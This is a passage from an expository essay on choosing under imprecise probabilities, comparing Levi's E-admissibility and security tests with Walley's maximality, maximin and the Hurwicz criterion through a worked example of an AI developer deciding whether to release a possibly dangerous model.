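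For maximality, the developer compares options in pairs. Option g beats f if the smallest value of E_p(g) − E_p(f) across the credal set is above zero. Comparing every option with every other takes k(k − 1) programs. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) describes an algorithm that at least halves this number. It sorts the options by expected utility under any one probability function from the set. The top option is E-admissible, and therefore maximal, so it needs no further check. Each of the others needs comparing only with the options above it, because an option lower in the list has no higher expected utility under that probability function and so cannot beat it.

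E-admissibility takes one program per option, but each program is larger because it tests whether the option is at least as good as all its rivals at a single p. For the restricted release, p would have to be at least 0.425 and at most 0.3, so the program has no solution. With 100 options, interval dominance takes 199 programs, maximality takes at most 4,950 with the sorting method, and E-admissibility takes 100 larger ones. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) says E-admissibility takes much more computation than the other criteria it covers, and suggests finding the maximal options first and testing only those.

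Troffaes had proposed a similar shortcut, screening out options by interval dominance before looking for the maximal ones. In the 2019 benchmarks, this helped one older algorithm but not the new one, which was fastest in every scenario without the screening. Speed matters little to a developer with three options, but it can matter in machine learning, where the options may be the many labels a classifier could give an image. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists both maximality and E-admissibility as ways to decide which labels to keep.

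*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) gives an algorithm that works from a finite list of choices, so the developer doesn't have to start with explicit probabilities. For example, a developer that would reject the restricted release if the only alternative were waiting has implicitly ruled out every p up to 0.3.

If the developer fills the gaps between individual forecasts, no option's lower or upper expectation changes, but the set of E-admissible options can. Suppose the restricted release were worth 2.1 instead of 1.5. It would then be best for p between 0.395 and 0.42. The option is E-admissible if the credal set is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.6, but not if the set contains only the five forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, because none of them falls in that range. Maximality keeps the option in both cases, because pairwise comparisons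 depend only on the endpoints, 0.1 and 0.6, which both sets contain.

Levi requires the set of probabilities to include every value between the forecasts. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane drop this requirement in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, and they prove that any two different sets of probabilities allow different choices from some menu. A developer that thinks 0.4 is a reasonable estimate, even though no forecaster gave it, should include the values between the forecasts. If the forecasts come from two rival theories and nothing in between makes sense, the developer has a reason to leave those values out.

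### Levi against Walley

Levi and Walley both accepted that a rational person may hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They disagreed about whether to rule out options like the restricted release, which isn't best under any probability in the set, even though no single rival beats it under all of them.

Levi's 1999 paper argues against maximality with two versions of one choice. In the first version, a bet on a proposition H wins $55 if H is true and loses $45 if it is false. A bet against H has the payoffs reversed. The person can also decline both bets, for a sure $0. The probability x of H can be anything from 0 to 1. In expectation, the bet on H is worth 100x − 45 dollars and the bet against it 55 − 100x. These add up to 10, so one of the bets is always worth at least $5 and declining is never best.

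In the second version, each bet's payoffs are $10 lower, so a winning bet gains $45 and a losing bet costs $55. The values of the two bets now add to −$10. When x is between 0.45 and 0.55, neither bet is worth more than $0, so declining is best.

E-admissibility removes declining in the first version and keeps it in the second. Maximality keeps all three options in both, because in every pair either option could turn out better. Levi considers this a serious defect because maximality depends only on which option wins each pairwise comparison and not on how large the differences are, and those differences make declining sensible in one version but not the other. He argues that just as a person should not judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, they should not accept an option that no permissible probability makes best. Levi had allowed maximality in certain special cases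 in 1980, but withdrew this after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

In the running example, the restricted release is worse than the best option by at least 0.5 at every p. The developer knows this without knowing p, but it does not know whether the better option is releasing now or waiting. This is the strongest point on Walley's side. If the developer gives up the restricted release and releases now, it may get an expected utility of −2 instead of 1.5. Neither releasing now nor waiting is better than the restricted release across the whole range of p.

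Bradley defends maximality with a principle he calls union consistency. If a diner would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, then steak should be acceptable when all three are on the menu. Maximality satisfies this principle, while E-admissibility violates it by allowing the restricted release against either rival alone but not against both together.

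The principle is persuasive for steak, because people usually suppose that the diner has a single ranking of dishes. It is less persuasive for the developer, because the third option does better in the very cases that favour the restricted release in each pairwise comparison. The restricted release does better than releasing now if p is high, but waiting does better still at those probabilities. It does better than waiting if p is low, but releasing now is then worth more than 4. Bradley himself accepts that imprecise choice need not follow a single scale when he rejects a different consistency principle, citing a race car that wins against one opponent but loses when there are others on the track.

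Bradley also concedes that maximality is too permissive. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and one bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny bonus whatever happens. The bet on ten heads looks clearly worse, but it is better by the amount of the bonus if the coin always lands heads or never does, so it is maximal. E-admissibility keeps it for the same reason. A stricter rule based on regret (how far an option can fall short of the best one available) removes the bet on ten heads but violates union consistency. Bradley concludes that every stricter rule he examines has some flaw, and that maximality is necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable choice.

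### What the axioms show

In *Archimedean Choice Functions*, De Bock (2020) identifies exactly which principles separate the two rules. Both satisfy a shared group of conditions, including that adding the same payoffs to every option must not change which ones survive. A rule that meets these conditions is maximality, for some set of probabilities, if and only if it is also "binary", meaning that an option survives from a menu exactly when it would survive a two-way choice against each of the others.

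If the rule is "mixing" instead of binary, it is E-admissibility. Seidenfeld and colleagues have a similar axiom that is easier to state. If an option would be unacceptable if every lottery over the available options were added to the menu, it is also unacceptable without those lotteries. Maximality violates this axiom.

De Bock also proves that a rule with both properties must maximise expected utility under a single probability. A developer that keeps a range of probabilities therefore has to give up one of the properties. It can't choose between the rules by showing that one leads to certain loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that, under both rules, if a person clearly prefers each bet in a finite collection to not betting, the bets can't add up to a loss in every state.

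*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin) proposes a criterion between E-admissibility and maximality, which lets the chooser set how far a maximal option may depart from being E-admissible. It also measures how E-admissible an option is by the size of the set of probabilities under which it is best. In the running example, releasing now is best over three fifths of the range and waiting over two fifths. The three fifths is not a 60% chance that releasing is right, because the developer has no grounds for giving equal stretches of the range equal weight.

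### Choosing by lottery

To see what the condition about lotteries means for the developer, suppose it draws a random number and releases now with a 20% chance, and otherwise waits. Without D, this lottery is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. With D, it is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2. The lottery's expected utility is therefore 2 at every p, and it beats the restricted release throughout. A lottery with any chance of release between about 13.4% and 30% would also beat the restricted release for p from 0.1 to 0.6.

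Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a theorem by David Pearce that explains this. If an option is not best under any probability, some lottery over the available options does better in every state. In the other direction, Troffaes shows that no lottery can beat an E-admissible option at every p, because at a p where that option is best, the lottery's expected value is an average of the options' expected values, none of which is higher.

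So if the developer can choose any lottery over its options, maximality also removes the restricted release. Levi reports that Walley thought it reasonable to assume that people can randomise in this way. If they can, maximality and E-admissibility coincide, and little is left to dispute. Lotteries also distinguish the two versions of Levi's example. Tossing a fair coin to decide which way to bet is worth 5 in the first version and −5 in the second, so it beats declining only in the first. Schervish and colleagues found exceptions to the rules' agreement, but these involve credal sets that are missing part of their boundary, so they don't apply to a range from 0.1 to 0.6 that includes both ends.

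Levi thinks decision problems in which a person can choose every lottery over the simple options are "the exception rather than the rule". He adds that if all these lotteries were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options, because there are infinitely many lotteries over any two options. Applied researchers tend to agree. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) counts a lottery only if the analyst has listed it as a separate strategy, arguing that strategies in health economics are discrete and often impossible to randomise.

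An AI developer can easily generate a random number, but it must also be able to commit itself to the result. If the draw comes up "release", the developer again faces an option worth anywhere from −2 to 8, and its board or a regulator may refuse to let a random number decide. If the lottery isn't really available, Bradley sees no reason why it should count against the restricted release, since whether an option would be rejected from a larger menu seems irrelevant to a choice from a smaller one. Levi's objection still stands, because the restricted release isn't best at any value of p, whether or not the lottery is available.

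Releasing the model to a fifth of users is a different option from the 20% lottery. The lottery gives the model to everyone or to nobody, while a partial release always gives it to some people, even if the developer picks them at random. The two would be worth the same only if a fifth of the users brought exactly a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm, and if withholding the model from the rest kept four fifths of the value of waiting.

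Harm in particular may not shrink in proportion, since one malicious user can be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the partial release brings a benefit of 2 without D. With D, it causes harm of 8 but keeps 4 of the 5 that waiting would have gained, for a total of −4. Its expected utility is 2 − 6p, which is 1.4 at p = 0.1 and −1.6 at p = 0.6. The restricted release, at 1.5, beats it at every p in the range. With better monitoring or more carefully chosen users, a partial release could instead be worth more than the lottery. The developer has to estimate the partial release's own payoffs and add it to the menu as a separate option.

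## Levi's ordered tests: expected utility first, caution second

In the running example, E-admissibility rules out the restricted release and leaves the developer with releasing now and waiting. Expected utility can't decide between these two, because each is best for some p between 0.1 and 0.6. Levi proposed using other standards at this point, in a fixed order, each applied only to the options that remain after the earlier ones. He presented this proposal in 1974, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (reprinted 2016), and later revised parts of it.

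The first of the three tests is E-admissibility. An option is then P-admissible if, among the E-admissible options, it does best at keeping the E-admissible options available. Finally, an option is S-admissible if it has the highest security level among the P-admissible options, where the security level measures how badly an option can turn out. Each later test compares only the options that passed the earlier ones. The restricted release is the most secure of the developer's three options, since it is worth 1.5 whatever happens, but it fails the first test, so its security is never considered.

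Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, explains why it is legitimate to apply a further standard after expected utility. When two options tie under a single probability function, nobody objects if the chooser uses some other consideration to pick one. Expected utility can't separate incomparable options either. Levi distinguishes equal options from incomparable ones, but he thinks the chooser is just as free to use another consideration in both cases.

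### A rule for belief

The preference for keeping options open began as a rule about what to believe. In *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Olsson (2006) traces most of Levi's later work on knowledge to his first book, *Gambling with Truth* (1967), in which Levi treated forming a belief as a decision problem. An inquirer has a list of rival answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. She can accept a single answer, a weaker statement such as "A or B", or only that the truth is somewhere on the list. Stronger statements are more informative but more likely to be false.

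How much risk of error she will take for the sake of information depends on her index of boldness, q, a number above 0 and no higher than 1. In the 1967 version, accepting a statement that covers k of the n answers, with a total probability of P, is worth

P − qk/n.

Each answer she keeps adds its probability to the expected utility and subtracts q/n. She should therefore reject every answer with a probability below q/n and accept that the truth is among the rest.

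Suppose a model does surprisingly well on a test of dangerous knowledge, and an evaluator considers three explanations. The model has the knowledge (A, probability 0.5), it saw the questions during training (B, 0.3), or the grading software is faulty (C, 0.2).

| Index of boldness | Value of accepting "A" | Value of accepting "A or B" | Value of accepting only "A, B or C" | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
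| 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 | "A" |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | "A or B" |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |

With an index of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.2, which equals the probability of C, so the evaluator does equally well whether she rejects C or keeps it. Under Levi's rule for ties, she accepts the weaker statement, so she keeps C and suspends judgement among all three. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he took the same approach to inquirers with more than one E-admissible answer. He argued that picking one would be arbitrary unless the choice left later inquiry free to settle the matter.

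This works for beliefs because a weaker statement is always available. An inquirer who can't decide between A and B can accept "A or B". A developer can't carry out "release or wait", because a lottery between the two still results in one or the other, and the restricted release is a third action with its own payoffs. The developer can suspend judgement about D indefinitely but must still do something on the release date, so the rule for ties doesn't determine which action to take.

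### Keeping options open

P-admissibility applies the idea to action as far as possible. Suppose the developer would release the model by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone could then run a copy, and the developer could never take the weights back. If it waits, it can still publish next month. Only waiting preserves the other E-admissible option, so only waiting is P-admissible, and the developer doesn't need to apply the security test. If it would instead offer the model through its own servers, it could withdraw the model later. Waiting would then have a smaller advantage, but still some, because the developer can't undo help that the model has already given.

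P-admissibility can rule out the option that security would favor. Suppose that by waiting the developer would lose an important contract, so that waiting has a utility of −4 without D and 11 with D. The expected utility of waiting is then 15p − 4. Releasing now is still better below p = 0.4, and waiting is better above it. The lowest expected utility is −2.5 for waiting and −2 for releasing, so a developer that went straight to security, measured in this way, would release, whereas it would wait if it applied P-admissibility first.

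But waiting gets credit for flexibility only if it is E-admissible, so if all the forecasts were below 0.4, the developer would release no matter how hard the release was to reverse. Waiting also preserves only the option to release next month, which may be worth much less than releasing now if a competitor releases first. And if the developer has already included the chance to release later in its payoffs for waiting, P-admissibility counts the same advantage twice.

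Levi made little use of P-admissibility outside inquiry. In 1982 he described it as a test of whether any available choice can express suspense between the E-admissible options. He said it rarely matters in gambling and other practical decisions, and he left it out of his examples. It might matter when a release is irreversible. It makes no difference in the running example, because waiting also has the higher security level, so the developer can go directly from E-admissibility to S-admissibility.

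### The tennis bet

To apply S-admissibility, the chooser has to decide what counts as a bad outcome. Levi shows how much this decision matters with a bet on a tennis match, adapted from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, whose decision rule he was criticising. A spectator, Miss Julie, knows nothing about the two players. Their abilities give player 1 some objective chance of winning, which for all she knows could be anything from 0 to 1.

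She has loose opinions about which chances are more likely. At one extreme, she puts three quarters of her belief on chances below one half and a quarter on chances above it, spread evenly within each half. Her probability that player 1 wins is then ¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ¾ = 3/8. At the other extreme, she reverses the weights, which gives 5/8. Every probability between 3/8 and 5/8 is permissible.

Someone offers her a bet that costs P to enter and pays 1 if player 1 wins. Its expected utility is her probability that player 1 wins minus P, and refusing is worth 0. Accepting is better at every permissible probability if P is below 3/8, and refusing is better at every permissible probability if P is above 5/8. At any price from 3/8 to 5/8, both options are E-admissible, so she needs the security test. Levi describes three ways of fixing the security level, which differ in what they treat as the possible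 cases. At a price of 1/2, they give these results.

| Possible cases | Security of accepting | Security of refusing | S-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result of the match | −1/2 | 0 | Refusing |
| Each chance that player 1 might have of winning | −1/2 | 0 | Refusing |
| One case only, that somebody wins | Anything from −1/8 to 1/8 | 0 | Both |

If the cases are the results of the match, the worst case is that player 1 loses and the bettor loses 1/2. If the cases are player 1's possible chances of winning, the bettor works out the bet's expected utility for each chance and takes the lowest. This is also −1/2, since player 1 might have no chance. The two methods would give different values if she knew that the chance was between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest expected utility would then be 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, but she could still lose 1/2 on the match.

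If Miss Julie counts only one case, the bet's security level is the whole range of its permissible expected utilities, which runs from below 0 to above it. Neither accepting nor refusing is then more secure, so both remain admissible. Levi thinks few people would see it this way, but he doesn't call it irrational. She might be tempted to look for a more decisive measure of security, but she isn't obliged to.

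With either of the more decisive measures, Miss Julie buys the bet only at prices below 3/8 and sells it only at prices above 5/8, so she does neither across a range of 1/4. A person with a single probability would switch from buying to selling at one price.

The order of the tests matters when the price is 1/8. She could still lose 1/8 by accepting, so refusing is more secure. But accepting has an expected utility of at least 1/4 at every permissible probability, so she accepts without considering security. The rule that Gärdenfors and Sahlin favoured applies caution to every option, so under that rule she would refuse if every chance from 0 to 1 were possible.

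A developer could measure an option's security level by its worst payoff, which is −10 for releasing now and 0 for waiting. The developer could instead use the lowest expected utility across the credal set, which is −2 for releasing now and 0.5 for waiting. The second measure resembles Levi's method of looking for the worst chance, but it isn't quite the same, because a chance is a fact about the players, while Levi thinks a permissible probability is neither true nor false.

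He argues for keeping them apart. Suppose Miss Julie thought that either 0.9 or 0.1 was the true probability for her to use, and gave the first a probability of x. She would then have to use 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). Unless x is 0 or 1, this is neither 0.9 nor 0.1, so she would have ruled out both numbers she was supposed to be undecided between.

For the developer, "p is really 0.6" describes a possible case if p stands for something objective, such as the share of models trained in this way that turn out to be dangerous, but not if p only represents what an evaluator is willing to believe. The developer can still use the lowest expected utility as its measure then, but it would be taking the bottom of the range of expected utilities that Levi gets from a single case, and choosing the bottom is itself a decision about how cautious to be.

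### Comparing second-worst cases

Levi mentions a more elaborate version of the test for when two options have equally bad worst cases. The chooser compares their second-worst cases, then their third-worst, and so on until they find a difference.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two plans for releasing a model, F and G. Without D, F has a utility of 10 and G has 6. If D holds, F has −6 and G has 1 when misuse is limited, and both have −10 when it is widespread. The forecasts leave both plans E-admissible because they disagree about how likely limited misuse is. The plans' worst cases are equal, so the developer compares their second-worst cases and chooses G because its 1 is higher than F's −6. F's advantage of 4 in the best case doesn't affect the choice.

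The refinement is less help with Ellsberg's urn, where many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". A bet on any one colour pays $100 in one case and $0 in two, and a bet on any two colours pays $100 in two cases and $0 in one, so the bets in each pair have the same payoff at every rank. Dividing the cases more finely doesn't produce the common pattern either, because each extra case for a colour improves both bets that include it. If the chooser counts odd-numbered and even-numbered red balls as separate cases, for example, red beats black, but "red or yellow" also beats "black or yellow".

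Levi explains the usual answers by changing the cases used to measure security to the possible compositions of the urn. There are 61 of these, since the urn may contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60. Each of the two popular bets has the same expected payoff under every composition, while its rival has a lower expected payoff under its least favourable composition. A person who measures security by the worst composition will therefore choose red and then "black or yellow".

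### When an option leaves the menu

In the full running example, a developer who tests first for E-admissibility and then for security chooses to wait. If a regulator bans full release, only waiting and the restricted release remain, and both are E-admissible. The developer then chooses the restricted release because its security level is 1.5, against 0.5 for waiting.

| Available options | E-admissible | S-admissible, by lowest expected utility |
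|---|---|---|
| Release now, wait, restricted release | Release now, wait | Wait |
| Wait, restricted release | Both | Restricted release |
| Release now, restricted release | Both | Restricted release |
| Release now, wait | Both | Wait |

Banning full release, the most dangerous option, leads to more deployment. The developer was never going to release the model fully, but without that option it chooses a restricted release instead of waiting.

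This breaks a consistency condition that the economist Amartya Sen called property α. If an option is admissible on a large menu, it must also be admissible on any smaller menu that includes it. Waiting is admissible when all three options are available, but not when the only options are waiting and the restricted release. Levi's 1982 paper reverses the condition, stating it as a ban on choosing from a small menu what one rejected from a larger one. Ordinary maximisers do this whenever they take their second choice because their first is unavailable. Levi states the condition correctly in 1999 and adds that E-admissibility on its own satisfies it. An option that is best at some p is still best at that p when another option is removed. The violation comes from adding the security test, since removing an option can bring a safer one into the group that the test compares.

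Gärdenfors and Sahlin considered this a strong objection. Levi replies that the condition is compelling only if "admissible" means "best". If a diner's choices follow a single ranking, the best dish on a long menu is still the best on a shorter one. But the developer's expected utilities don't rank its options on either menu. Security ranks them, with the restricted release first on both menus, but the developer consults security only about options that pass the first test. Levi denies that whatever the developer finds admissible must be best, so the objection can't simply assume it. He also counts the violations in the theory's favour.

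The reply defends the logic well, but it is less convincing as a defence of the decision to wait. If p is low, restricted release is better than waiting, and it fails the first test only because full release would be better still. But the developer then rejects full release as too risky. So it waits, with an expected utility that may be as low as 0.5, after ruling out a certain 1.5 from restricted release because of a full release that it doesn't carry out.

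Levi accepts this consequence in a variant of his example with two opposed bets. Miss Julie now has no useful opinion about the match, so every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible. A bet on player 1 gains 55 or loses 45, a bet on player 2 gains 54 or loses 46, and declining both pays nothing. As before, at every probability at least one bet has a higher expected utility than declining, so declining is never E-admissible. Levi's tests select the bet on player 1 because its worst outcome is a loss of 45 rather than 46. Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought that declining was intuitively the best option. Levi answers that if she found out the true chance, whatever it was, she would not decline.

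That is true, but she has to choose before she can find out, so what she would do if she knew is a weaker guide. Levi's argument shows that declining isn't best in expected utility, but it gives her less reason to risk losing 45 when she could be sure of losing nothing.

Menu dependence also gives some power to whoever draws up the menu. A manager who dislikes the restricted release can defeat it by keeping full release formally available, even if everyone expects the developer to reject full release. Levi's tests apply to the options the chooser really has, so a developer using them should check that it could carry out each option on its list.

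### Caution without pessimism

People often call someone who chooses by worst cases a pessimist, and a result by the statistician Abraham Wald gives this some support. He proved that, under certain conditions, the option with the best worst case also has the highest expected utility under one probability distribution, which he called the "least favorable". A cautious person then acts as if she believed that distribution.

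Levi replies that Wald's theorem requires that the chooser can take any lottery over the options, which she often can't. His more fundamental reply is that she turns to security only after her beliefs have failed to settle the choice. The option she ends up with will be best under some permissible probability, but choosing that option doesn't mean she adopts that probability. He concludes that using security this way shows no leaning towards optimism or pessimism.

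The running example supports him. A pessimist who settled on p = 0.6 would wait when all three options were available, as Levi's developer does. If full release were banned, the pessimist would still wait, because waiting is worth 3 at that probability and the restricted release only 1.5, whereas Levi's developer would switch to the restricted release. No single value of p explains both of the developer's choices, because preferring waiting to full release requires p to be at least 0.4, and preferring the restricted release to waiting requires p to be at most 0.3. So when a developer waits because waiting is more secure, outsiders shouldn't conclude that it thinks the model is probably dangerous, or even that p is above 0.4.

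Levi also leaves much about the security test to the chooser. He calls it the test he favours and says it would be foolish to insist on one rational way of determining security levels. He thinks the method reflects a person's goals, values and moral or professional commitments, much as her utilities do. A footnote in his 1974 paper suggested that one method was the rational one, but he withdrew the suggestion in 1978. His theory therefore permits the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment but does not require them.

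The theory allows different measures of security, so two developers with the same forecasts and payoffs can both follow it and act differently. One compares worst payoffs and has to wait. The other treats each option's whole range of expected utilities as its security level, finds that −2 to 8 and 0.5 to 3 overlap, and may release. A promise to be cautious whenever forecasts leave the choice open therefore commits a developer to very little unless it also says how it measures security.

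### Steele's objection

Levi presents the security test as a modest addition. A person with a set of probabilities has already given up one axiom of expected utility theory, the requirement that she can rank any two options. Using worst cases to choose between options she can't rank doesn't seem to depart any further from the theory. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, argues that a rule of Levi's kind does depart from it by more than giving up a complete ranking, though she finds good reasons for using sets of probabilities and thinks such a rule is very plausible.

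Ellsberg's two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow. In the first pair both bets then pay nothing, and in the second pair both pay $100. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, a payoff that two options share in some state should not affect the choice between them. Using a set of probabilities does not alone violate this principle, because adding the same amount to both bets on yellow leaves the difference between their expected utilities unchanged under every probability function. The same bets therefore remain E-admissible. The reversal from red to "black or yellow" appears only when the chooser compares security levels.

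The same thing can happen to the developer. Suppose it holds a contract that pays 20 if D is true, whatever it decides to do. Releasing now is then worth 10 in either state, and waiting is worth 0 without D and 25 with it. The two are still equal at p = 0.4, and the restricted release is still never best. But the lowest expected utility is now 10 for releasing immediately and 2.5 for waiting, so the developer should release immediately, even though the contract pays the same either way. Any payment above 5 would reverse its decision, or above 10 if it measures security by worst payoffs.

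Levi replies, at least for the urn, that Savage's principle concerns preferences, and that a person who picks red because it is more secure doesn't prefer it in expected utility. The two bets are incomparable by that standard, both before and after the yellow payoff changes. This is correct as far as it goes, and it is consistent with his refusal to infer preferences from choices, but it doesn't remove the pattern in people's choices. Someone who merely lacked a complete ranking could choose either bet in each pair. Once she adds this security test, she has to switch from one to the other because of a payoff that both bets share.

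The developer could avoid this by using a measure of security that ignores shared payoffs, since Levi lets the chooser pick the measure. But that measure would treat Ellsberg's two pairs alike, because they differ only in a shared payoff, and Levi could no longer explain the usual answers. So Steele is right that the security test has a further drawback.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what the caution is meant to protect. A firm worried about bankruptcy has good reason to care about its total position, and a payment of 20 in the bad state makes release safer for the firm. If the developer is worried about harm to other people, the payment does not help them and should not be counted as 20 in the payoffs. Otherwise, an insurance policy that leaves the danger unchanged could switch the decision from waiting to releasing.

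## Other ways to settle the choice

A developer following Levi's rule first uses expected utility to rule out the restricted release, then considers security and chooses to wait. Many decision theorists skip the first step and rank all the options with one formula. When all three options are available, none of the three best-known formulas leads the developer to wait.

### Maximin expected utility

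The simplest formula ranks options by their lower expectations. If C is the credal set, the value of an option f is

V(f) = the smallest E_p(f) for any p in C.

The restricted release has the highest lower expectation, at 1.5, compared with 0.5 for waiting and −2 for releasing now, so the developer chooses it. Decision theorists call this rule maximin expected utility or Γ-maximin, and it is one way to make the precautionary principle precise.

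Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from another of Ellsberg's experiments. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability function fits these preferences, because black and red in urn B would both have to be less likely than one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If urn B could have any composition, the lowest expected value of a $100 bet on either of its colours is $0, while the same bet on urn A has an expected value of $50.

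They then ask which general principles would lead someone to choose this way. Expected utility theory includes an independence principle: if you prefer f to g, you should also prefer a lottery between f and some third option h to the same lottery between g and h. But h can act as a hedge. Tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on red in urn B gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, while tossing a coin between red and red is just a bet on red. So someone who is indifferent between the two colours may well care which of them is mixed with red.

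Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the independence principle only for cases where h is worth the same in every state and so can't hedge anything. They add uncertainty aversion, the principle that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They prove that a person satisfies these two principles, along with some standard ones, exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed and convex set of probabilities.

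The standard principles include completeness, which means the person can rank any two options. Levi rejects completeness, so the proof gives him no reason to adopt maximin. The theorem also derives the set of probabilities from the person's preferences, so it doesn't show that a developer whose forecasts run from 0.1 to 0.6 should apply maximin to that range.

In the running example, a developer could also hedge by using a lottery to choose between releasing now and waiting. Of these lotteries, the one with a 20% chance of releasing now has the highest lower expectation, 2. Under maximin, the developer would therefore prefer this lottery to the restricted release if it could commit itself to the result.

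Maximin uses only the least favourable probability, so one eccentric forecast can determine the choice. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1983), in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, address this by adding a measure of each probability function's reliability. The chooser first discards the functions that are too unreliable and then applies maximin to the rest. Suppose the developer's five forecasts are again 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. If it discards 0.6, the lower expectation of releasing now rises from −2 to 1, and the restricted release is still chosen. If it also discards 0.45, the lower expectation rises to 4, and releasing now is chosen instead. The result therefore depends almost entirely on where the developer sets the standard of reliability, which the formula doesn't specify.

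A developer with a best guess that it only partly trusts could use an older compromise by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, which Jansen and colleagues describe. It gives each option the value

t × (expected utility at the best guess) + (1 − t) × (worst payoff),

where t is the degree of trust. With a best guess of 0.35, the developer chooses the restricted release if t is below about 0.86 and releases now if t is above about 0.89. In the narrow band between them, it waits. Jansen and colleagues point out that this is the same as applying maximin to a set of probabilities around the best guess, which grows as trust falls.

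### A sure thing that no probability makes best

Under maximin, the developer chooses an option that isn't E-admissible. This happens easily when an option has the same payoff in every state. Such an option has the highest lower expectation, or ties for it, exactly when it is maximal. The developer therefore takes the sure payoff unless some single rival is better at every p.

Teddy Seidenfeld's three-option comparison shows the conflict between maximin and Levi's E-admissibility rule in its simplest form. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, a second pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event is between 0.3 and 0.8. The lower expectations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so maximin selects the sure 0.4. But at every probability one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so only the two bets are E-admissible.

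Jansen and colleagues add a fourth option, which pays 0.6 if the event happens and 11/35, or about 0.31, if it doesn't. Its expected value at a probability of 0.3 is exactly 0.4, so it ties with the sure 0.4 under maximin, even though it is better at every other probability in the range. If the sure payment rose to 0.41, maximin would favour the sure payment, although the fourth option would still be better at every probability in the range above about 0.34.

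This is an instance of a complaint about maximin in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022). If a credal set is like a committee, maximin gives the most extreme members too much power and ignores everyone in the middle.

Jansen and colleagues use their intermediate criterion to separate the two tied options. An option that isn't E-admissible can match all its rivals only if different probabilities are used for different rivals, and the criterion limits how far apart those probabilities may be. They suggest that the fourth option is preferable to the sure 0.4 because it passes at a stricter limit. In the running example, the restricted release needs two probabilities at least 0.125 apart, which is a quarter of the whole range.

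The best defence of maximin here is that the restricted release guarantees an expected utility of at least 1.5 at every p, which neither of the other options does. This is a good reason to choose it if falling below some level would be ruinous, but a weaker one if the developer makes many such decisions and can absorb a bad one. The restricted release falls short of the best option by at least 0.5 at every p, and by 6.5 at the lowest p.

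### Weighing the best against the worst

Someone who finds maximin too gloomy can also give weight to the upper expectation. The Hurwicz criterion values an option at

α × (lower expectation) + (1 − α) × (upper expectation),

where α, the pessimism index, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is maximin. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes how the economist Leonid Hurwicz, in a paper of 1951, also gave a first characterisation of all the rules that depend only on the best and worst cases, which Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy up.

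In the running example, releasing now is worth 8 − 10α, waiting is worth 3 − 2.5α, and the restricted release is worth 1.5. The developer releases now if α is below 0.65 and chooses the restricted release if α is above 0.65. It never waits, because even at α = 0.65, where waiting comes closest to being the best option, it is worth 1.375 and the other two options are worth 1.5.

Pessimism here means giving more weight to each option's worst case, not believing that the model is dangerous. A person who feared the worst about the model would wait, but no degree of this pessimism leads to waiting, because the worst case differs between options. Releasing now does badly if D is likely, while waiting does badly if D is unlikely. As α rises, the developer in effect uses a higher p to judge releasing now and a lower p to judge waiting. At α = 0.65, p is 0.425 for releasing now and 0.275 for waiting.

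Arrow and Hurwicz defended rules of this kind for a person who knows nothing about which state is true. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* lists their four conditions. Removing some options must not change which of the remaining ones are best, as long as at least one original winner remains. Relabelling options or states must make no difference. Deleting a state must also make no difference if every option has the same outcome there as in some other state. Finally, an option that is at least as good in every state as a winning option, and better in some, must also win. Under some regularity assumptions, the choice can then depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes.

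The condition about duplicate states rules out giving every state equal weight. The review illustrates this with an investor who considers three economic scenarios. If she splits the first scenario by whether there is life on Mars, no stock's payoff changes, but the first scenario now counts twice and a different stock comes out best. If she then learned that there was no life on Mars, she would switch back to the original stock.

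This argument is good for a person in complete ignorance, but a developer with forecasts from 0.1 to 0.6 knows more. If the developer ignored the forecasts and applied the Hurwicz criterion to the payoffs alone, it would release now for α below one third, wait for α between one third and 0.7, and choose the restricted release for α above 0.7. So the claim that a Hurwicz developer never waits holds only if the developer uses the forecasts.

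### Minimax regret

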